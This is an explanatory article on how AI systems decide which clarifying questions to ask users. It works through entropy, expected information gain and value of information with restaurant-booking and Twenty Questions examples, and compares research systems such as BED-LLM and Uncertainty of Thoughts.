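# How AI systems choose clarifying questions, and how the quality of those questions is measured

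## What makes one clarifying question better than another?

A clarifying question is one that an AI system asks its user to get information that the request leaves out or leaves ambiguous. Rao and Daumé (2018) use nearly the same definition in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*. Such questions matter because people rarely write down everything a task depends on, and the gaps make the system more likely to fail. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, measured this effect in software engineering. They took reports of software problems from a standard test set, had a language model rewrite them with some kinds of information missing, and gave both versions to a coding agent. The agent resolved 43.8% of the complete reports and 23.7% of the incomplete ones.

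A well-chosen question can recover part of that loss, but asking many questions doesn't guarantee success. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) compares models on workplace tasks where they could ask for help. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, mostly specific and practical ones, and finished the task in 3% of sessions. Claude asked far less often, with broader questions, and finished the task in 11%. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any particular question, but it does show that the number of questions is a poor measure of their quality.

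### Whether to ask, what to ask, how to word it

A system that receives an incomplete request must decide whether to ask a question, what to ask about, and how to word it. Researchers divide these decisions in slightly different ways. In *ConvAI3*, Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) organized a public challenge around when to ask and how to generate the question. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) separates when to ask from what to ask, and adds how to respond properly to the answer.

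An AI system can be right to ask a clarifying question and still ask a poor one. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to know "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a financial table that lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The system should ask a question here, but the question only helps if it gets the user to specify the year, and a vague request for more context may not. When Li and colleagues relied on prompting alone, their models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

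A question on a useful topic can also be worded so that few users can answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues contrast "What internal error handling logic failed?" with "What URL appears in the error message?" Information about errors was the category most strongly associated with success in their data, so the first question has an excellent topic, but hardly any user could answer it. The second is easy to answer but may matter less.

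The quality of a question depends on what it is about and how it is worded. Whether to ask is mostly a separate problem, except when a system can estimate the value of its best available question and compare it with the value of going ahead without asking. A single calculation then picks the question and decides whether to ask it. The REVOIR system from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) works this way.

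### Booking a restaurant

Suppose a user writes, "Book a restaurant for my team on Thursday." Two things are unknown. The team may want to sit indoors or outdoors, and the system has no reason to favour either, so each has probability 0.5. There is also a 0.1 probability that one of the guests has a severe nut allergy. The two are independent, so learning the seating preference doesn't change the probability of an allergy. Here are five questions the system might ask.

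- "Should the restaurant serve food?"
- "Which day is the booking for?"
- "How high are your guests' nut antibody levels?"
- "Would you like to sit indoors or outdoors?"
- "Does anyone in the group have a severe nut allergy?"

Asking whether the restaurant should serve food is useless, since every user would say yes. Asking for the day is redundant, because the request already contains it. The question about antibodies concerns something important, but the person organizing a team dinner won't know the answer. The questions about seating and the allergy are both good, for different reasons. The system can't guess the seating answer, because either option is equally likely. The allergy answer is probably "no", but that guess would be wrong one time in ten, and a guest could then end up in hospital.

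### Five properties of a good question

The answer to a good clarifying question has to be uncertain. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the game of Twenty Questions, where a language model tries to identify a famous person. Once the model knows that the person was born in the 20th century, it gains nothing by asking about the 19th. It also gains nothing by asking whether the person was born in Antarctica, because the answer is "no" for everyone on its list of candidates.

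Besides being uncertain, the answer has to depend on what the system is trying to find out. Choudhury and colleagues consider asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal. Nobody could predict the answer, even after learning that the person is Hugh Laurie, so hearing it does almost nothing to help the system distinguish Hugh Laurie from Elvis Presley. In the restaurant case, the system might ask whether the user's office has an even street number. As with the seating question, the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, but it has no bearing on where the team wants to eat.

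The answer to a good question could also change what the system does. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, imagine a recruiter who can ask a candidate about relocating or about coffee and tea. The two answers may be equally hard to predict, but only the one about relocating helps the recruiter. Whether an answer could change what the system does depends on the available options as much as on the user. If every restaurant with a free table on Thursday has indoor seating only, asking about seating is much less useful, even though the answer is just as uncertain as before.

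A good question must also be answerable, meaning that the user can give a correct and usable answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues labeled questions for answerability by comparing each one with the shortened problem report and the original. A question was answerable if only the original contained the answer, redundant if the shortened version already had it, and unanswerable if the original lacked it. They acknowledge that the label only approximates what people know, since a real user may know more or less than the report contains. Making a question easier to answer can also make it less specific. Anyone can respond to "Can you provide more details?", but the response may not help much.

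Finally, a question should take little effort to answer. The user has to read it, think, perhaps look something up, and type a reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtract this effort from the benefit of asking, and let the user set how much it counts. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a mobile phone, records agents asking for a colour or a seating section without listing the options shown on the screen, which leaves the user to look them up. Extra questions can also make the system perform worse. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the coding agent's success often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, and they suggest that irrelevant answers crowd its context.

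### The loop that most systems share

Systems that choose questions by calculation mostly follow the same four steps. They form hypotheses about what the user wants, propose candidate questions, score them, and then ask the best one and use the answer to update the hypotheses. If something important is still unclear, they repeat the steps.

A hypothesis is one candidate for what the user wants, or for the fact the system is looking for. The restaurant request has four, one for each combination of seating and allergy. The system's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to them at a particular moment. Because the two unknowns are independent, each probability is a simple product (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, for instance):

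| | Severe nut allergy | No such allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Outdoors | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is, in bits. It is zero when one hypothesis has all the probability, and highest when every hypothesis is equally likely. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and so does the seating. The allergy has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because the probability of "no allergy" is 90%. The entropies of independent unknowns add up, so the belief shown in the table has an entropy of about 1.47 bits. This number doesn't account for the harm of a wrong guess about the allergy, which could put someone in the hospital.

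The restaurant example supplies the hypotheses and their probabilities, but with ordinary language the system has to produce them. Choudhury and colleagues have a language model generate a varied batch of hypotheses, discard those that contradict earlier answers, and treat the rest as equally likely. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also have a language model propose the hypotheses, but then a model rates how well each one fits the conversation, and the ratings become weights. The resulting belief is an approximation in both cases, and if the true intention is not among the hypotheses, the scores don't account for it.

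Next, the system proposes a shortlist of questions, since the possible questions are endless. Choudhury and colleagues sometimes show the language model its own hypotheses and prompt it for questions that split them into roughly equal groups. *SAILOR* (2026), which questions users about the unknown parameters of an optimization problem, uses three templates: it can ask for the exact value, ask whether the value is above or below a threshold, or ask the user to confirm an estimate. The shortlist limits how good the chosen question can be, because a scoring rule can only pick from the questions on it.

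Systems differ most in how they score questions. To score a question before asking it, a system must predict how the user would reply under each hypothesis. For example, a user with an allergic guest would say "yes" to the allergy question, and a user without one would say "no". From these predictions, the system can calculate the question's expected information gain (EIG), which is the average fall in entropy the answer should bring. Or it can calculate the value of information (VoI), which is the expected improvement in its final action, before subtracting any penalty for asking.

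Each of these measures captures only some of the five properties. EIG is higher for questions whose answers are uncertain and depend on what the user wants, but it doesn't measure whether the answer would change anything. It reflects answerability only if the imagined replies include "I don't know". VoI accounts for the consequences of the answer, but requires a way to score how good each outcome would be. Other scores address particular gaps. *SAILOR* multiplies the expected fall in entropy by a weight for the importance of the parameter, while *Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) divides the expected fall by the cost of the question.

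Scores for wording don't measure how well an agent chooses questions in general. *iPrefBench* used a second language model to grade each message for specificity, answerability and whether it offered options. All the agents scored nearly perfectly, yet they frequently failed to notice that they needed to ask something.

After the user replies, the system updates its probabilities. If the user says "outdoors", the system can drop both indoor hypotheses and rescale the rest, which leaves 0.1 for outdoors with an allergy and 0.9 for outdoors without. This is risky when replies are unclear, because misreading one answer can permanently remove the true hypothesis. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) therefore uses a softer update, which keeps a low weight on candidates that contradict the answer and a moderate weight on candidates for which the question has no clear answer.

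Some systems don't run the loop explicitly. The model that Li and colleagues train has no list of hypotheses. It takes the conversation as input and either asks a question or answers, and the reward during training shapes that choice in place of an explicit belief.

### Who answers the questions

Building and testing these systems takes many answers, most of which come from user simulators rather than people. A user simulator is a language model that plays the user and answers from a hidden description of what the user wants. Li and colleagues use GPT-4o with the user's true intention in its prompt, while Vijayvargiya and colleagues use GPT-5 with the complete problem report. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use two different models of the user. The assistant uses one to simulate possible replies, and the other gives the actual replies. If the same model did both, the assistant could predict the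 user's behaviour unrealistically well.

Simulators make experiments cheap and repeatable, but they also make some questions look better than they are. A simulator whose description includes "one guest has a severe nut allergy" can always answer a question about allergies, whereas the real organizer of the dinner may never have checked.

### Origins

The ideas behind these scores are much older than language models. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, adapted Claude Shannon's theory of communication to measure how much information an experiment provides to the person who runs it, when the aim is to gain knowledge and not to reach a decision. In "Information Value Theory" (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, Ronald Howard objected to using that kind of measure to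 guide decisions. He pointed out that if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, learning of either carries the same amount of information. He proposed valuing information by what a decision maker would gain if a clairvoyant revealed the uncertain fact in advance. Clarification entered work on search and dialogue gradually. The TREC 2004 HARD track, a shared evaluation for search systems, let participants ask for clarification, according to *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (2022), and *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) cites work from 2005 on dialogue systems, which mostly handled narrow domains. In 2018 Rao and Daumé used a version of Howard's idea to rank clarifying questions on internet help forums. A year later *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019)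 supplied over 10,000 question–answer pairs for web search and a system that retrieved candidate questions and selected one to ask. Among current systems, Choudhury and colleagues take their score from Lindley, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues take theirs from Howard.

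## How is the information in an expected answer calculated?

The amount of information a system gains from a question depends on the answer. Before asking, the system can calculate the average gain over the possible answers, which is called the question's expected information gain (EIG).

### Entropy, and the expected fall in it

Entropy is an average of surprise. If the system gives a hypothesis the probability p, learning that the hypothesis is true carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. That is 1 bit when p is 1/2, 3 bits when p is 1/8, and nothing when the system was already certain. Weighting each surprise by its probability gives the entropy:

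H(W) = Σ p(w) × log₂(1/p(w))

W stands for what the user wants, and the sum runs over every hypothesis w. In the restaurant example, the answer to the nut allergy question has a 0.1 probability of being "yes", which would carry 3.32 bits, and a 0.9 probability of being "no", which would carry 0.152 bits. The average weighted by these probabilities is 0.469 bits.

To score a question, the system works out what its belief would be after each possible answer a, and averages the entropies of those beliefs according to how likely each answer is. EIG is the current entropy minus that average:

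EIG = H(W) − Σ p(a) × H(W | a)

The restaurant request starts with an entropy of 1.469 bits. The calculation assumes that the user knows the answers and gives them truthfully. If the system asks about seating and the user answers "outdoors", two hypotheses remain, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and an entropy of 0.469 bits. "Indoors" leaves the same amount, so the seating question has an EIG of exactly 1 bit. If the system asks about the allergy, either answer leaves 1 bit of entropy about the seating, so the EIG is 0.469 bits. By this measure, the seating question is more than twice as good.

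### The same number, calculated from the answers

EIG can also start from the uncertainty about the answer, A:

EIG = H(A) − Σ p(w) × H(A | w)

H(A) is the entropy of the answer before the system asks, and H(A | w) is the entropy that would remain if the system knew that w was true. A truthful user's wishes determine the answer to both restaurant questions, so H(A | w) is 0, and subtracting it from H(A) again gives scores of 1 bit and 0.469 bits.

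The two formulas agree because the total uncertainty about the user's wishes and the answer can be calculated in either order. It equals H(W) plus the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the wishes are known, and it also equals H(A) plus the uncertainty about the wishes that remains once the answer is known. Setting these sums equal and rearranging turns one formula into the other. Both give the mutual information of the wishes and the answer, which is how much knowing either one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

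Calculating from the answers is often easier, since a yes/no question has two answers however many hypotheses there are. But the equality requires all the probabilities to come from one consistent model. Choudhury and colleagues point out that a language model doesn't meet this condition, because the probability it gives to a hypothesis and an answer together depends on which it produces first.

### Unpredictable answers that carry no information

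The answer to the question about the office's street number has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as for the seating question. But knowing what the team wants would not make the street number any easier to predict. The average of H(A | w) is therefore also 1 bit, and the EIG is 1 − 1 = 0. A system that scored questions only by the entropy of their answers would give both questions the same score.

The subtraction also accounts for wrong answers. If a user answers a yes/no question incorrectly with probability p, the question can yield at most 1 − H(p) bits, as *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) shows for search problems. With a 10% error rate, the seating question yields 0.531 bits instead of 1, and the allergy question yields 0.211 bits instead of 0.469. The allergy answer becomes harder to predict because the chance of hearing "yes" rises from 10% to 18%. This raises the answer's entropy to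 0.680 bits, but 0.469 bits of that is noise.

An answer of "I don't know" has a similar effect. If half of all organizers would say it, whether or not a guest has an allergy, the EIG of the allergy question halves to about 0.235 bits.

Repeating a question can make up for some errors. If the user's errors are independent, asking about seating twice yields 0.742 bits in total. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) contrasts this kind of error with persistent noise, where the same question always gets the same answer. For example, an organizer who wrongly believes that nobody has an allergy will give that answer every time, so asking again adds no information.

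### Splitting the hypotheses evenly

When every hypothesis fixes the answer, there is no noise to subtract and EIG is just the entropy of the answer. For a yes/no question, that entropy is highest when both answers are equally likely, so the best question is the one that divides the hypotheses most evenly. With eight equally likely hypotheses, the possible divisions score as follows:

| Hypotheses on each side | EIG in bits |
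|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.000 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.954 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.811 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.544 |

Eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits, so three questions that each split the remaining hypotheses in half always identify the right one. Checking the hypotheses one at a time takes 4.375 questions on average.

The two sides have to be equal in probability, not necessarily in number of hypotheses. Both restaurant questions divide the four hypotheses two and two, but the seating question divides the probability 0.5 and 0.5, while the allergy question divides it 0.1 and 0.9.

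A question with more than two possible answers can yield more than 1 bit, and the "most even" split can then be defined in several ways. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation for Uniform Decision Tree* (Li, Liang and Mussmann, 2019) uses the rule of making the largest remaining group as small as possible. That rule ranks a 4/4 split of eight hypotheses and a 4/2/2 split equally, but their EIGs are 1 bit and 1.5 bits. For yes/no questions, the rules all pick the same question.

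### Other measures of usefulness

Psychologists have used several other measures to judge which questions people ought to ask. Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, compared them on an imaginary planet where every creature is either a glom or a fizo. In one of his cases 70% are gloms, and a visitor who meets a creature can ask whether it wears a hula hoop or whether it drinks iced tea. About 57% of gloms wear a hoop and no fizos do. About 95% of gloms drink tea, and so do 56% of fizos. The table gives the scores that follow from Nelson's definitions, each averaged over the possible answers:

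| Measure | What it averages | Hula hoop | Iced tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Fall in entropy | 0.281 bits | 0.158 bits |
| Probability gain | Rise in the chance that the best guess is right | 0 | 0.099 |
| Impact | Absolute change in the probabilities | 0.240 | 0.165 |
| Diagnosticity | How many times likelier the answer is for one kind of creature than for the other | Infinite | 2.96 |

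The hoop question has the higher information gain, which is Nelson's name for EIG, and the tea question has the higher probability gain. Without asking anything, the visitor can guess "glom" and be right 70% of the time. A hoop proves that the creature is a glom, but only 40% of creatures wear one. For the other 60%, the odds become even, so the visitor is still right 40% + 30% = 70% of the time after asking about the hoop. The tea question never makes the visitor certain, but it raises the success rate to about 80%. A visitor who has to guess after one question should ask about tea. If more questions are allowed, the hoop question has the advantage of leaving less uncertainty.

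Nelson's definition of information gain gives a question the same expected score as Kullback–Leibler distance, which measures how much an answer changes the probabilities of the hypotheses. The two measures can differ for a single answer, because an answer that casts doubt on the most probable hypothesis can raise entropy. Its information gain is then negative, while its Kullback–Leibler distance is positive. The average information gain over all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, is never negative.

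Diagnosticity is the hardest of these measures to defend, because it is infinite for any question that has even a tiny chance of ruling out a hypothesis. Nelson recorded the features of about 500 people walking across a university campus and calculated which one would best reveal a passerby's gender. Asking about hair length would lead to a correct guess 93% of the time. Beards and skirts had infinite diagnosticity, because no woman had a beard and no man wore a skirt, but asking about a beard would lead to a correct guess only 59% of the time, and asking about a skirt only 52%.

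He also had students rank four questions about gloms and fizos. Of the 148 usable rankings, 32% matched information gain exactly and 27% matched probability gain and impact, which give the same ranking when two hypotheses are equally likely. None matched diagnosticity. This is good evidence against diagnosticity as an account of how people judge questions, but it provides little evidence for choosing among the other measures.

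The choice of measure matters more as the list of candidate questions grows. In Nelson's simulations with random probabilities, the measures produced different rankings in 7% of trials with two questions and in over 99% of trials with fifteen.

### Choosing one question at a time

A system that expects to ask several questions can choose greedily, by asking whichever question has the highest EIG now, updating its belief, and repeating. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) traces this approach to work by MacKay in 1992 and describes it as the gold standard. The system can instead plan ahead, choosing each question partly for the questions it makes possible later.

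Greedy choice can take more questions on average than another plan, even in simple cases. Suppose the team wants Italian food with probability 0.4, and Thai, Indian, Greek or Mexican food with probability 0.15 each, and the system may ask any yes/no question. "Italian or Thai?" gives the most even split, 0.55 to 0.45, and has an EIG of 0.993 bits. "Italian?" has a slightly lower EIG of 0.971 bits. But a "no" to "Italian?" leaves four equally likely cuisines, and two more questions always identify the right one. A "no" to "Italian or Thai?" leaves three, which can't be split evenly. Starting with "Italian?" therefore takes 2.2 questions on average, while the greedy plan takes 2.3.

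The gap can be larger when the system has only certain questions to choose from. Finding the best plan is then NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives the strongest bound then known for greedy choice among yes/no questions, when all questions count equally and each hypothesis determines every answer. The average number of questions is at most ln(1/p) + 1 times the best possible, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. In the restaurant example p is 0.05, so the limit is about four times the best possible. The bound covers the worst case, and in this example the greedy and best plans both take two questions.

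Li, Liang and Mussmann tightened the guarantee for greedy choice when hypotheses are equally likely. The more questions the best plan needs, the smaller the factor by which greedy choice can exceed that number. They also constructed cases where greedy choice exceeds it by about as much as their bound allows, so a better analysis couldn't remove the gap.

A different guarantee applies when the number of questions is fixed in advance. Greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best plan's expected value, provided that the value of a question never rises as answers come in. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) attributes this result to Golovin and Krause. EIG doesn't always meet the condition. If the user mentions that a guest carries an adrenaline injector, the probability of an allergy might rise from 0.1 to 0.5, which would increase the EIG of the allergy question from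 0.469 bits to 1 bit. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) therefore warns that the guarantee doesn't hold when a system chooses each question after seeing the previous answer.

Greedy choice does worst when questions are useful only in combination. Suppose the team eats at one of two restaurants, and the system considers asking "Where did you eat last time?" and "Do you want to go somewhere different this time?" If all the possibilities are equally likely, neither answer alone helps predict where the team wants to go, but both together determine it. Each question has an EIG of zero about the choice of restaurant, so a greedy system has no reason to ask either.

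Golovin and colleagues built a large version of this problem with 1,024 options. One question is worthless by itself but makes ten others useful, and these eleven questions together always find the right option. A greedy system never asks the first question, because it scores zero and checking any single option scores slightly higher. The system therefore checks options one at a time and needs about 512 questions on average. Choosing greedily by value of information (VoI) fails in the same way.

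Their remedy, EC², is still greedy but uses a different score. It considers every pair of hypotheses that would lead to different final choices and weights each pair by its probability. A question breaks up a pair if the answer eliminates at least one of the two hypotheses, and EC² picks the question expected to break up the most total weight. In the example with two restaurants, asking where the team ate last time breaks up three of the four pairs, so the question gets a positive score under EC² but zero under EIG. On average, EC² asks at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best possible strategy.

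Looking ahead would also find the useful combination, but the number of questions to score grows quickly. With ten yes/no candidates at each turn, a greedy system scores ten questions, while a system looking three turns ahead has 4,000 possible third questions to score. Nelson adds that planning a sequence, unlike judging one question, requires knowing how the answers depend on one another. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, observe that methods that calculate EIG while a language model is running typically look only one step ahead.

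### Assumptions behind the calculation

EIG measures only progress in narrowing down the hypotheses on the system's list. If the team wants a private room and no hypothesis includes one, asking about private rooms scores zero, because the answer wouldn't help tell the listed hypotheses apart. Some conversations have no natural list. De Lima and Yang give the example of a recruiter who learns unexpectedly that a candidate worked at NASA, which opens up questions about the mission and the candidate's role. A calculation over a fixed set of possibilities would have assigned no value to this discovery.

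The hypotheses on the list also have to differ in ways that matter to the task. Golovin and colleagues describe a case with many equally likely hypotheses where the system only needs to know whether one particular hypothesis is true. One question could answer this. But if the system calculates EIG over the full list, every question about a single hypothesis gets the same score, so on average it asks about half the hypotheses before it can stop.

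The probabilities have to be right as well. A system that put the chance of an allergy at 0.01 would give the allergy question an EIG of 0.081 bits, about a sixth of the correct value. A system that treated all four restaurant hypotheses as equally likely would give it 1 bit, the same as the seating question. Choudhury and colleagues weight their hypotheses equally and accept this second error because they found that a language model's own probabilities concentrate too heavily on a few candidates.

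Finally, the system needs an accurate model of how the user answers. If it expects truthful, well-informed replies but the user is guessing, it will predict a gain of 1 bit from an even split and learn nothing. It will also become more confident after each reply, because it treats the guesses as facts. The usual calculation for a sequence of questions also assumes that, for a given set of user wishes, earlier exchanges don't affect later answers. Hartmann and colleagues note that this holds in Twenty Questions, where they train their model. It may not hold for a person who gets tired or changes their mind after hearing the options.

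## Do language models choose informative questions, and does calculation help?

A developer can prompt a language model to ask the most informative clarifying question it can, without having it calculate EIG. The calculation takes many extra calls to the model, so it is only worth doing if it leads to better questions than the model chooses unaided. Four studies that compare the two approaches mostly use guessing games, where a hidden target makes it easy to check whether the questions worked.

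### How BED-LLM picks a question

BED-LLM, the system that Choudhury and colleagues built, works with an existing language model and needs no training. In a game of Twenty Questions, it repeats these steps on every turn:

1. It prompts the model for a varied list of about 15 candidates for the hidden target.
2. It checks each candidate against the earlier answers, and rejects any for which the model gives one of those answers a probability below 0.2. Candidates from the previous turn stay on the list if they pass the check.
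3. It gives the remaining candidates equal weight.
4. It prompts the model for 15 questions, each with a fixed set of answers, that would split the list roughly in half.
5. It takes every pair of candidate and question, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. From these it calculates the EIG of each question.
6. It asks the question with the highest EIG and adds the answer to the conversation. If only one candidate is left, it guesses.

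Step 2 includes a check because language models do not reliably stay consistent with the answers they have already received. In one game, earlier answers had established that the target was a man associated with civil rights, but GPT-4o-mini's list of 15 candidates still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. The equal weights in step 3 offset the model's tendency to favour a few candidates. When Choudhury and colleagues sampled 200 separate guesses partway through a game, most of them repeated a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh.

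Step 5 uses the version of the formula that starts from the answers, so each EIG in the table below is the first number minus the second. Choudhury and colleagues made up the figures, which are in bits, to illustrate a game about famous people:

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once the person is known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
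| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answers to the questions about Europe and metal are almost equally hard to predict, but the model has information about where each candidate comes from and none about which kind of metal they prefer. The question about artists is a poor one because most candidates would give the same answer, and the answer is often unclear even for a known person, presumably because people disagree about who counts as an artist.

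### Results in Twenty Questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. They told the system the target's category but never showed it the list of targets. They gave the target to a separate copy of the language model, which answered the questions. The system succeeded if its best guess after 20 questions was correct.

They ran the test with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o had these success rates:

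| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Written reasoning before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Most even split of the candidates | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Highest entropy of the answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Highest EIG | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The even-split method assumes that each candidate determines the answer. The entropy method uses the model's answer probabilities but leaves out the subtraction, so it would rate the metal question almost as highly as the Europe question.

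With only 100 targets per category, each of these rates has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the gap between 88% and 93% on animals could be chance. The overall pattern is much less likely to be chance, because EIG beat both alternatives in all 18 combinations of model and category. It beat the entropy method by 13 points on average and the simple prompt by between 16 and 72 points. The advantage remained when a different language model answered the questions.

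Simpler calculations have worked less well. Letting GPT-4o reason in writing did as well as choosing questions that split the possibilities evenly when the answer was a celebrity, and better when it was a thing. It also costs far less.

The gap between the simple prompt and BED-LLM also overstates the effect of choosing better questions. BED-LLM checks its candidates against earlier answers before it guesses, and the simply prompted model doesn't, so some of the gap may come from better guessing. To separate the two effects, Choudhury and colleagues ran another version that kept the checks and the way of proposing questions, but prompted the model to pick the most informative question by its own judgment. GPT-4o then identified 70% of the animals, compared with 93% when the questions were chosen by EIG. Across all 18 combinations, choosing by EIG did better by 32 points on average. The models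 could write informative questions but were poor at recognizing which of their questions were most informative.

### What the calculation depends on

Without the check on candidates, the calculation can do worse than a simple prompt, because a question that divides a list of impossible candidates evenly doesn't help find the right one. When Choudhury and colleagues removed the check, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%, compared with 45% for a simple prompt. The unchecked version did worse than the simple prompt in 11 of the 18 combinations.

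Performance also depends on which probabilities come from the language model. BED-LLM uses the model to predict the answer to each question, which has only a few possible values. Choudhury and colleagues also tried the reverse, in which the model assumes each possible answer in turn and gives probabilities to the candidates. The two methods would agree if the model's probabilities were consistent, but they aren't, and with the reverse method GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell to 70%. With Qwen2.5-72B, the reverse method took 41 hours to run the full set of animals, compared with two and a half hours for BED-LLM.

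BED-LLM predicts each answer from the candidate alone, without showing the model the earlier conversation. Including the conversation lowered the success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations that Choudhury and colleagues tried. For GPT-4o on animals, it fell from 93% to 86%.

The calculation may not need many candidates. In one example, five questions ranked in the same order with ten candidates as with 85. The system only has to find the best question, so errors in the EIG values don't matter if they leave the order unchanged.

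BED-LLM still takes much longer than prompting. Qwen2.5-72B finished all 100 animals in 26 minutes with a simple prompt, and in 45 minutes when it picked questions from a list by its own judgment. BED-LLM took 2 hours and 29 minutes. The subtraction adds almost no time because it reuses answer probabilities that the system computes anyway.

### Looking several questions ahead

BED-LLM evaluates only the next question, so it can miss questions that become useful in combination. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by simulating the conversations that might follow. Its main method starts from a known list of possibilities, such as the diseases a patient might have, and treats them as equally likely.

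A language model first proposes several yes-or-no questions. For each one, it sorts the possibilities into those that would produce a "yes" and those that would produce a "no". For each possible answer, the model then proposes follow-up questions about the possibilities that remain and sorts those possibilities in the same way. Repeating this a few times builds a tree of possible conversations.

Every question in the tree earns a reward for splitting its possibilities evenly:

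Reward = H(A) / (1 + |p(yes) − p(no)| / λ)

H(A) is the entropy of the answer, and λ controls how heavily the formula penalizes uneven splits. If λ is 1, a question that splits eight possibilities into three and five has an EIG of 0.954 bits but a reward of only 0.763. The penalty can't change which question scores highest one turn ahead, because entropy already favours the more even split, but it does change the totals over several turns. The system adds up the rewards along each branch, weights the branches by their probability, and asks the opening question with the highest expected total.

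Hu and colleagues tested the method on Twenty Questions, simplified medical diagnosis and basic troubleshooting. Across several language models, it improved the success rate by 38.1% on average compared with direct prompting. Direct prompting has neither the scoring nor the lookahead, so this figure doesn't show how much the lookahead contributes.

The tree grows quickly. If the model proposes three questions at each point and the system looks three questions ahead, the full tree contains 129 questions. Building it to choose one question would take 43 calls to propose questions and 129 to sort the possibilities.

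### Using possible solutions as hypotheses

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, have the language model attempt the user's task several times and treat each attempt as a hypothesis. They suspect that language models are better at solving problems than at working out what to ask, partly because their training data contains few clarifying questions. Comparing several solutions lets the system use its problem-solving ability to help it choose a question.

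One of their examples is a request for a program to remove "all elements that occur more than once" from a list of numbers. Given the list 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, one program might keep a single copy of each and return 4, 3, 5. Another might delete every repeated number and return 3. Both programs fit the request, so the system has reason to ask which result the user wants.

In the coding experiments, the system could give the user a test input and a proposed output to confirm or reject, or give only the input and ask for the correct output. It ran its candidate programs to find the answer each one implied, so it didn't need a language model to predict the answers. A reference program with the correct behaviour answered the questions in place of a user.

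Kobalczyk and colleagues compared test cases that the model proposed directly with test cases that had the highest EIG out of five. They used 48 problems from HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, and 47 from APPS, which is harder. After four confirm-or-reject questions, the model wrote new programs, and the table gives the percentage that passed the hidden tests:

| Model | HumanEval, unaided | HumanEval, EIG | APPS, unaided | APPS, EIG |
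|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.0 | 65.8 | 18.5 | 26.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 62.4 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.8 | 87.5 | 60.1 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.6 | 81.5 | 62.9 | 75.3 |

EIG helped every model on both sets, though the gain for GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval is within the margin of error. Asking questions does more than resolve ambiguity, because a confirmed test case also gives the model a worked example that helps it write correct code. This applies to both methods of choosing questions, so it doesn't by itself explain why EIG did better.

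The three systems make different assumptions and have different costs:

| | BED-LLM | Uncertainty of Thoughts | Active Task Disambiguation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | A list that the model generates and checks each turn | A known list that shrinks with each answer | Solutions that the model generates each turn |
| Predicted answers | Probabilities | A definite yes or no | One definite answer per solution |
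| Lookahead | None | Several questions | None |
| Main cost of choosing a question | One prediction for each pair of hypothesis and question | One call for each question in the tree | One prediction for each pair, or none if the system can run code |

Kobalczyk and colleagues count 125 model calls per turn for their version of Twenty Questions, which uses 20 solutions and five questions. Running code avoids the 100 calls that predict answers. They argue that computation is cheap compared with a user's time and will get cheaper. Their formula can also subtract a penalty for asking a question from the expected information gain, but they kept this penalty constant in the experiments, so it never affected the choice.

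Choudhury and colleagues treat the scores from both of these systems as variants of the even-split method, which did worse than EIG in all 18 of their combinations. But their even-split method looked only one question ahead, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the tree that Hu and colleagues use.

### People, models and calculation in Battleship

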